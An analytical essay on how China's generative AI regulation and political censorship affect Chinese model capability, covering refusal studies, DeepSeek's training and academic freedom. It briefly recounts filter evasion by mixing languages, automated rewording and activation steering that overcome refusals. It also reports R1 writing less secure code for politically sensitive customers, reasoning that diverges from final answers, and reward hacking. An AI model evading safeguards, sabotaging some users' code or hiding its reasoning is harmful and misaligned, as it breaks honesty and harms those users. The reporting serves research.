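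In *AI in Chains*, written after the final text came out, Ciel Qi still expected the rules to stall Chinese generative AI. Qi gave three reasons that later evidence can test. Content controls would narrow the training data and make the models worse. Paperwork, assessments and the training of data labellers would drain small companies' resources, and by one estimate Qi cites, such companies made up 44.2% of those that had filed algorithms. Users afraid of generating something illegal would stay away or turn to foreign chatbots, depriving Chinese developers of revenue and feedback. Qi added that the slowdown was "not inevitable", since Beijing had called the rules interim and might amend them.

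Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, thought such fears were overblown. She thought the Chinese state had strong reasons to regulate the AI industry lightly, because the state also promotes, finances and buys AI. Asia Society also saw a bias towards innovation. It expected the CAC to enforce the rules the way regulators had enforced China's 2021 privacy law, first against a group of major apps and only gradually against others.

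The two sides mostly agreed about what the rules said but disagreed about whether the wording or the government's interests would decide how officials enforced them. The pessimists had a strong case, since a category as vague as "harmful information" lets officials forbid nearly anything. Zhang's side could point out that between April and July the government had already given way on the clauses that threatened the industry most.

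### Launches and approvals

The rules delayed the first public launches. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it only to invited users and business customers. The general public got access on August 31, more than five months later and 16 days after the Measures took effect. ChatGPT had been open from its first day to anyone who registered. Much of Baidu's wait came from the absence of settled rules to comply with, a one-time cause of delay.

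After that, approvals accelerated. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. That makes 238 new ones in 2024, or about 20 a month. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) records another 446 in 2025. The total had reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, according to the CAC's announcement of filed generative AI services (2026), and approvals ran at 66 a month in September and October. Local offices had also registered 955 applications built on approved models.

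These totals are good evidence against the fear that the CAC would let only a handful of chatbots through. They are weaker evidence about delay, because they leave out the companies that failed or gave up and don't show how long the successful ones waited. They also don't measure the quality of the best model, so China could approve many chatbots and still fall behind.

Foreign products may have a harder time. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. According to a November 2026 headline on the business news site Yicai (2026), the service's filing in China had just been extended to Apple's tablets and laptops. Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so it is unclear how much of the two-year gap was due to the review. Chinese developers may even have gained from this barrier, because it gave them a large home market with few American rivals.

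### Users and small companies

Qi's forecast about users was wrong. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year earlier (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). Some users might have preferred ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China, and the Measures let the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Chinese developers still got the users and feedback that Qi expected them to lose.

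The burden on small companies is harder to judge. For a text-only model, the standard requires a company to check at least 5,600 items by hand: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At a minute each, that takes about 93 hours. Writing 3,000 test questions and keeping them up to date takes longer, and the company must also filter all its training data and review every piece of safety labelling. Alibaba would barely notice this work, but a start-up with ten employees would, particularly if it had to repeat the process after a rejection while its investors waited for revenue.

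Most small companies avoid the heaviest duties by building on an approved model, which helps to explain why entrepreneurs keep starting AI companies. They founded 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. These figures don't show whether the rules discouraged some start-ups from training their own models. If they did, China has fewer laboratories trying unusual ideas than it otherwise would.

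Many small developers may also be ignoring the rules. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported in its *AI Monthly* (2026) that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. The comparison is rough because the campaign may have counted very small programs and other kinds of offences, but it suggests that many products reach the public without full compliance.

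### Later duties

Beijing has kept adding to the rules. The Interim Measures already required labels on AI-generated images and video. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has specified the form of visible labels and the hidden data in each file, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that supports basic research and addresses risks, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The rules on human-like chatbots, which led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw companion features, took effect in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Artificial Intelligence Services* dates their adoption to April 10, so companies had about three months to prepare.

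The labeling and companion rules can make a product more expensive or remove it from the market, but neither limits the size or capability of the models a laboratory trains. They could affect frontier research only by reducing revenue. Losing companion chatbots may hurt the companies that ran them, but these products have little to do with the coding and science tests that analysts use to compare the two countries.

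### Delay, drag or cap

The rules acted mainly as a delay, and mostly on products. Ernie Bot's five-month wait is the clearest case. Even a review before every launch acts as a delay if each review takes the same time. Suppose officials hold every finished model for two months while the laboratory carries on with the next. Each release then comes two months late, but the lag stays at two months. The review becomes a drag only if waiting slows work on later models, for example because the company loses income or feedback in the meantime.

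Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic released a model of about the same level, on the scale Raschka uses. If official review had held up the finished model for longer than that, Moonshot must have completed it before Anthropic's release, which is possible but unlikely. The review therefore probably delayed this model by less than two months, and may not have delayed it at all. The standard also calls only for an in-house assessment after an important update, which suggests that companies can improve an approved service without waiting for officials each time.

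The rules probably still slow development somewhat, because engineers who write refusal questions are not improving the model's reasoning, and filters for political content will discard some useful text. Nobody has measured either effect. Developers everywhere filter their data and test their models before release, so the comparison should count only the extra work that Chinese rules add. For a large laboratory, that work probably costs little compared with training.

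The rules have not capped what models can do. Neither the Measures nor the standard limits a model's size or ability, and the pass marks don't rise as models improve. A more capable model may even pass more easily, since it can better distinguish questions about Chinese history that it should answer from those it should refuse. The strong form of the forecast, that censorship would stall Chinese AI, has therefore proved wrong. Zhang's argument about how regulators would behave was more accurate, but it can't show whether training a model to be politically careful also makes it less capable.

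## Political censorship inside Chinese models

To pass the official test with the outer filter off, developers have to censor the model itself. They can do this when they choose its training text and when they train it to behave like an assistant. They usually put filters around the finished service as well. Censoring the model could weaken China's position at the frontier if training it to avoid politics also makes it worse at mathematics, code or science.

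### How developers censor a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers can censor this stage, called pretraining, by leaving documents out. China's rules effectively require them to leave out anything the Communist Party considers sensitive, according to the legal scholar Ge Chen, cited in Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (2025).

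Filtering out political content could lower a model's general ability because filters often delete whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which unwanted words often turned up in otherwise harmless text. A filter that removed every page about the Tiananmen protests would also remove biographies of Fang Lizhi, an astrophysicist who became a dissident, along with any astrophysics in them. The loss might still be negligible, since few pages about algebra or programming mention politics and the web has many other explanations of whatever was deleted.

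The closest experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on text filtered to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The strictest filter, a list of blocked terms, removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering did some harm to general knowledge, but less when a second program rechecked the documents the list had flagged. A careful political filter would probably do little harm too, though political terms may be spread more widely through ordinary text than terms from dangerous biology.

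Chinese developers don't seem to have filtered their training data very thoroughly. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) examined a Qwen3 model that refused to answer 92% of a set of sensitive questions about Chinese politics but still had substantial knowledge of those subjects, including several points of view.

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the better ones. They censor the model by including refusals and approved answers among the examples, or by rewarding such responses during reinforcement learning. This training changes the same parameters that the model uses for mathematics, so it could make the model worse at mathematics or evasive in general.

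The damage might be small if there are few political training examples and developers mix them with other training. For R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and politics can only have been part of that set. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a last round of reinforcement learning that ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps, while still rewarding correct mathematics and code.

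Some of R1's censorship is in its parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which R1 censored political answers in more than one language and passed the censorship on to models distilled from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) for alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3.

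The filters around a service check both questions and answers. Nancy Yu, who tested four Chinese models for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024, describes filters that force the user to restart the conversation after a forbidden word. These filters are easy to fool. The Decoder article *China's race to dominate AI may be hindered by its censorship agenda* recounts how Peter Gostev, an AI specialist at the British company Moonpig, got DeepSeek's chatbot to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words. A filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can only withhold answers, not make the model less capable. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the filter.

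### What the models refuse to answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published by Pan and Xu in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, compares four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and a DeepSeek model) with five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). Pan and Xu asked the models 145 questions about Chinese politics, covering events that censors had removed from social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They used both Chinese and English, except with Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese, and they generally repeated each question in 100 separate conversations.

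BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu looked for explanations other than government pressure. Models might learn caution from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Weak technology or different customers might also explain the refusals, but then Chinese models should have refused harmless questions too. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably.

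ChatGLM's results are another hint that regulation increases refusals, since the version Pan and Xu tested refused least and came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also came from a university group, which may explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also a little old, as they wrote the questions in June 2023 and only one of the Chinese models, DeepSeek's, is from after that year.

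Newer models behave similarly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China and 24% when they concerned a foreign democracy. A general tendency to refuse political requests can't explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. The gap was smaller for American models, which refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about democracies. Like Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Chinese regulation is the cause.

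Their other tests bear more directly on ability. They asked the Chinese models to classify the same requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four never refused this task, and they correctly recognised 95% of the criticism that involved no organising. These models could therefore draw distinctions that their refusals did not reflect. An automated search for new wordings also overcame about three quarters of the refusals in a separate set of English requests, so the models evidently still had the ability to answer.

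Western and Russian models also refuse some political questions. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in all groups, mostly aimed at each developer's home audience. Such censorship could therefore put China behind only to the extent that Chinese models are censored more than Western ones.

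### Removing the refusals

If political training holds a model back, removing its effects might improve the model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove them from R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company trained R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about those topics. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the original model censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive test questions, and the new model, R1 1776, censored none.

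The new model was no better at general knowledge, reading or mathematics, where its test scores stayed within a few tenths of a percent of the original's. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, or about a third of one problem. DeepSeek's own paper reports 79.8% for the original R1, the same as the uncensored model's score, so a change this small could easily come from differences in testing.

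Perplexity's *R1 1776* concludes that removing the censorship had no impact on core reasoning. Perplexity was promoting the model and chose the tests, so its claim is not sufficient evidence on its own. Microsoft, which also had a product to promote, describes a separate attempt in *MAI-DS-R1*. It trained R1 on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples, and found general ability on par with the original. It also found that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on mathematics problems in Chinese, which Perplexity's published scores don't show.

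Microsoft's finding points to a weakness in all such experiments. Suppose political training cost a model *C* points on some test. Removing the refusals recovers a fraction *r* of that loss, but the removal does damage of its own, worth *d* points. The score then changes by

rC − d.

A result near zero may mean that censorship did no damage, that the damage was permanent (so *r* is zero), or that the gain from removing the censorship was offset by new damage from the removal. The experiments make it unlikely that R1's refusals were suppressing much mathematical ability, but they can't show how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek had never censored it.

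García-Ferrero and colleagues reduced the model's political refusals by adjusting its internal activity while it was running, without retraining it or otherwise changing its parameters. They work for Multiverse Computing, which sells modified AI models, but some of the scores they published are unfavorable to the method.

| Qwen3 model, before → after | Political questions refused | School mathematics | Programming | Engineering questions |
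|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 96.7% → 96.1% | 95.7% → 93.9% | 76.9% → 67.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 95.0% → 95.1% | 87.2% → 86.6% | 66.8% → 66.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, standard | 89.1% → 32.7% | 93.4% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 73.2% | 61.6% → 61.2% |

None of these scores rose by more than a quarter of a point. The large model's nine-point fall in engineering is probably a side effect of the adjustment, since the small models lost almost nothing. The mathematics test is also not very informative, because a model that already scores 97% has little room to improve.

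### Political words in coding tasks

The best evidence that political training can affect technical work comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company asked R1 to write code for 50 tasks and added irrelevant phrases about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. It tested 121 combinations of phrases five times on each task, for a total of 30,250 requests. It ran the downloaded model, so DeepSeek's outer filters could not affect the results.

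When prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of the code R1 wrote was vulnerable to attack. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code.

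CrowdStrike sells security software and benefits when customers worry about insecure code, but its study was designed reasonably carefully. Another language model graded the answers, and its classifications of code as vulnerable or not were 91% accurate when CrowdStrike checked them against a person's on 85 samples. The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks because it is based on only 250 answers, which gives the eight-point difference a margin of error of about seven points even if all the answers were independent. CrowdStrike also picked it out of 121 combinations, though the similar results for the other sensitive groups make pure chance less likely.

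The cause is uncertain. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek taught R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. R1 might also write worse code for any customer who sounds controversial, whatever the reason. CrowdStrike reports the Western models' vulnerability rates only for prompts without the phrases, so readers can't tell how unusual R1 is.

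Even if CrowdStrike is right about the cause, the effect would hardly change China's measured lag. Coding benchmarks rarely mention politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet, and CrowdStrike calls R1 a very capable coding model when prompts don't mention them. Customers whose work involves these subjects have more reason to worry.

### What safety training costs

Developers everywhere train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have measured what this does to reasoning. They call the loss a safety tax. In the definition used by *SAVeR²* (2026), it is the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it:

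tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ),

where J is the score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ the model's parameters before the training and θ its parameters afterwards. If the score does not fall, there is no tax.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training on plain refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.6 points in another model, LIMO. Training on safety examples with more reasoning reduced accuracy less but also left the models less safe. If political training lowered Chinese models' accuracy by 15 points, censorship would be a major handicap.

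Later work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to training examples that other models or people wrote in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting the examples to match the model's style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the plain refusals, without reducing safety. The method in *SAVeR²*, also meant to preserve general ability, rewards answers that a program can check and selects examples of moderate difficulty. None of this work deals with Chinese political censorship, but the same training methods can teach a model to refuse questions about either Tiananmen or explosives.

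DeepSeek's records show that it tested R1 before and after the final round of reinforcement learning, which included safety training.

| Test | Before the final round | After the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
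| Short factual questions in Chinese (C-SimpleQA) | 66.9% | 63.7% |

Mathematics, code and science all improved, and no result came close to a 15-point loss. The round also included more training in mathematics and code, which may have hidden a smaller loss from the safety training.

A constant performance loss of this kind would also set Chinese models back by a fixed amount of time without slowing their rate of progress. If political training took one point off every Chinese model on Epoch's index, China's lag would be about 26 days longer at the frontier's recent pace. The lag would grow further only if censorship took more points off better models.

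### Is there enough approved text?

A popular argument in 2023 and 2024 was that censorship would leave Chinese models short of training text. The Chinese government had released a politically approved dataset for language models, which The Decoder called far too small to train a capable model on its own. Models had generally improved with more training data, so according to this argument, a country that permitted only approved text would fall behind.

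The reasoning is sound, but Chinese laboratories have never trained only on that dataset. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the model beneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. An English physics textbook is as useful to a Chinese laboratory as to an American one. Even if a political filter removed 9% of this data, the same share that the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed, about 13.5 trillion tokens would remain.

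Models can also write some of the training text. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic (machine-written) text in V3-Base's pretraining data, though some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It later deliberately used such text when it trained R1 partly on reasoning that earlier versions of the model had produced.

Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This method required problems whose answers a program could check, and censors have little reason to object to such problems.

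State-approved text is plentiful on political subjects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an open collection of web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language part, closely matched these articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with close matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

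This material changes what models say about politics. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also described China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. American developers draw on the same Chinese web, so its bias doesn't clearly put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Chinese developers also lose the text they remove themselves, but very little of it is likely to concern mathematics or code.

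### Worse answers about politics and history

Damage to political knowledge is much easier to find. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese missed every key fact, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Some of these errors may reflect ordinary gaps in knowledge rather than censorship, but an invented biography misleads users more than a refusal does.

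In R1's final round of training, its score on the Chinese factual test fell by three points, while its score on the English equivalent rose by five. Its score on C-Eval, a broad exam in Chinese, rose from 86.4% to 91.8%, so its Chinese had not become worse in general. New refusals on sensitive subjects would produce this pattern, but other changes in the same round could have produced it too.

The harm is not always obvious to the user. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or encouraged people to mobilise. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often avoided a request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of the models' political answers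 in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals will miss many of them.

Censorship sometimes affects subjects that seem harmless. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Nancy Yu found that the downloadable version of Alibaba's model answered a question about the rule of law sensibly, while the version on a Chinese platform produced nonsense, including the phrase "the rule of Frosty". But on nonsensitive questions, the best Chinese models in Yu's small test came close to GPT-4.

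These failures matter to historians, journalists and companies studying Chinese policy, and they may also matter to Beijing. Chinese censors have traditionally tolerated some criticism because leaders learn from it about corruption and failed policies. Liu and colleagues argue that a model which refuses to help people write even harmless criticism deprives the government of that information. Most estimates of China's lag rely on tests that concentrate on mathematics, code and science, so a Chinese model can catch up on those tests while remaining unreliable on Chinese politics.

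## DeepSeek's success under political control

Political control could slow AI progress even if censoring a model doesn't make it less capable. It might make researchers timid, send money to the wrong projects or cut scientists off from new ideas. People who doubt this usually point to DeepSeek-R1, which a little-known company in Hangzhou released on January 20, 2025. In mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), the shock caused Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history.

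### A laboratory owned by a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. DeepSeek therefore didn't need venture capitalists, whom the crackdown had made cautious, or a product that earned money quickly. It doesn't seem to have relied on government venture funds either, although the Carnegie Endowment reports that China created an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018.

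In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr, Liang said that nobody on the team behind V2, an earlier model, had come back from abroad, and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students of leading Chinese universities. He said they could choose their own problems and use the company's chips without asking permission. Liang was competing for talent, so he had reason to make DeepSeek sound attractive. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives his account some support. It credits one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing the training algorithm, and two others with showing that rewards alone could teach a model to reason.

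DeepSeek also published its methods in detail and released the weights, so outsiders can examine many of its technical claims.

### The cheap model beneath R1

DeepSeek trained R1 on top of V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company kept V3 cheap to train and run.

V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but applies only 37 billion, or 5.5%, to any one token. In this design, the part of the model that picks the experts often keeps choosing the same ones and leaves the others unused. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number that affects only whether V3 picks it. After every training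 step, the company lowered the number for overused experts and raised it for underused ones.

Another method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model stores information about every earlier token as it writes, which takes a lot of memory in a long conversation. V3 stores a compressed version of this information and expands it when needed. It keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention of the same size would keep 32,768. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory but can introduce rounding errors.

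The final training of V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1 added 147,000 hours, or $294,000. These sums cover only the final training, though many people compared them with the budgets of whole American companies. DeepSeek warned that the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments, which a laboratory needs in order to decide what to train.

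### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that this greatly improved results, but it kept its training method secret. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question 16 times, and a program checks the answers and gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then scores answer *i* against the rest of its group:

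Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

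DeepSeek first applied GRPO to R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and it began to check its own reasoning. After about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps, it used the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering. DeepSeek presents this as a skill that emerged by itself. That is partly true, but the company also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider.

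R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand readable examples. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59%. A round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74%, and further training on about 800,000 examples and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%. In the first round, DeepSeek used only rewards based on fixed rules. It added neural networks that score answers by human preferences only after the model could reason reliably, because, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, a model can learn to raise its scores from such networks without improving.

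### R1's scores and DeepSeek's position now

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
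| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 effectively tied in mathematics, because the 0.6-point difference is less than a fifth of one problem. R1 was behind o1 in science and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used the scores OpenAI had reported, and the test conditions may have differed.

DeepSeek's newer models are much better than R1, but they trail Moonshot's, and CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that costs as little as $0.60 per million output tokens. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), the company said the model beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash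 debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests suggested good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek said an October update made the model faster and its answers shorter. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, still considered frontier models far more capable and closed rivals less likely to make things up.

### Why unfree societies might not lead

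The idea that freedom drives innovation goes back at least to Adam Smith. Its strong form is that a country that represses its people can copy technology but not lead in it. Supporters usually cite fear of dissent, political allocation of money, insecure property and restricted exchange of ideas.

Fear of dissent matters because new ideas often show that somebody powerful is wrong. There is good evidence of something similar in Chinese universities. In *Power and the Direction of Research* (2022), Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou collected publications from 109 leading universities and used language software to measure how closely academics' work resembled that of their leaders. An earlier draft, *Political Pressure and the Direction of Research* (2021), reports that academics began moving towards a new leader's topics immediately after the leader took office, and not before. This timing makes it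 unlikely that universities were simply appointing leaders whose subjects were already becoming popular. Some of the shift may still be harmless, because a new leader may know which subjects are promising.

When officials hand out money and posts, researchers also have reason to seek power instead of good ideas. *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia* found that becoming dean of an economics school added 0.7 articles a year to a person's output. The extra articles were written with colleagues at the same university, often outside the dean's earlier field, which suggests that deans gain co-authorships from their position. The effect was smaller at top universities and in leading journals. If AI is like economics, politics may distort the best research less than average research.

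Insecure property rights discourage projects that take years to pay off, since the owner may lose the company before then. High-Flyer took that risk with its own money, but an industry can't count on having many such owners. Restricting the exchange of ideas slows science because researchers can't build on or criticise work they haven't seen. DeepSeek hardly had this problem, since Chinese censors have little interest in papers about neural networks. It built V3 on the Transformer, a design from Google.

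R1 is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Its makers lived under an authoritarian government, but they worked in a laboratory with most of the freedoms that matter in the theory. R1 shows that such a laboratory can exist in China, but we can't infer from it how many others political restrictions may have prevented.

### Academic freedom and patents

The broadest test of the theory comes from Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Academic freedom and innovation*, who studied 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. More than 2,000 experts had rated how freely academics in each country could choose their research, exchange ideas and criticise the government, and how independent universities were. Audretsch and colleagues compared an index of these ratings with patent applications two years later. In simplified form, their equation is

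ln(patents in year *t* + 2) = β × freedom in year *t* + country + year + error.

The country term removes lasting differences between countries, such as size, and the year term removes worldwide trends, so the estimate of β comes mainly from countries whose freedom rose or fell over time. The estimate was 0.345 for an increase in freedom of one standard deviation, or roughly a third of the whole scale. This corresponds to 41% more patent applications, since e^0.345 is about 1.41. Citations of a country's patents, a rough measure of their quality, were 29% higher five years later.

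These effects are large but vary a great deal. With controls for income, population and migration, the increase in patents falls to about 32%. The effect is 115% among the 25 countries with the most patents, but slightly negative outside the top 75.

It is also hard to show that freedom caused the patents, because countries often become richer, more peaceful and freer at about the same time. Audretsch and colleagues tried to deal with this by using only the part of academic freedom that a country's earlier level of democracy could predict, and they estimated increases in patents of 56 to 61%. The method works only if democracy affects innovation solely through academic freedom, but democracies may also protect property better, for example. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about this assumption.

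China fits the pattern badly. It scored below 0.25 out of 1 for academic freedom in 2021, yet its patent office has received more applications than any other since 2011. Subsidies explain some of these applications, and many are of little value. Between 2011 and 2021, China's academic freedom score fell by 0.12 and that of the United States fell by 0.15. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that these declines reduced patents by about 12% in China and 15% in the United States. Recent changes in academic freedom would therefore not have widened the American lead.

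The results apply only partly to companies like DeepSeek. Audretsch and colleagues argue that universities are best at early, uncertain research, which needs freedom, while companies are better at later work, which benefits from hierarchy and a clear goal. Building V3 was mostly later-stage work. However, AI companies also do a lot of early research, and DeepSeek gave its staff more freedom than many professors have. Universities still train these researchers, so weak academic freedom could do harm that takes years to show. Some of that harm would spread beyond China, because Chinese and foreign companies can read each other's research.

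### Can an autocracy protect one field?

The opposing view is that a government can repress politics and still leave useful scientists alone. The Soviet Union did both. Under Stalin, officials destroyed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, but they largely spared the physicists who were building the atomic bomb. In 1957 the country took a real lead by launching the first satellite. Democracies have also run successful projects without much openness. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, quoting his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi, called for "an intensive freedom of the individual scientific worker", according to the economics publication ProMarket. Both men had just helped to build an atomic bomb in a secret US Army project.

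China has chosen AI as one of its protected fields. *China's Approach to AI* (Haiqing Yu, 2026) sums up the policy with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and companies put on the show. The state plans power stations together with data centres, has moved computing to western provinces with cheap electricity, and steers university places and funding towards computer science. Companies then compete with one another. About half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, though many work elsewhere.

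The party may also find chatbots easier to tolerate than social media. Carnegie points out that a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user at a time, while a post can spread to millions. The party can therefore accept some mistakes from a technology it wants.

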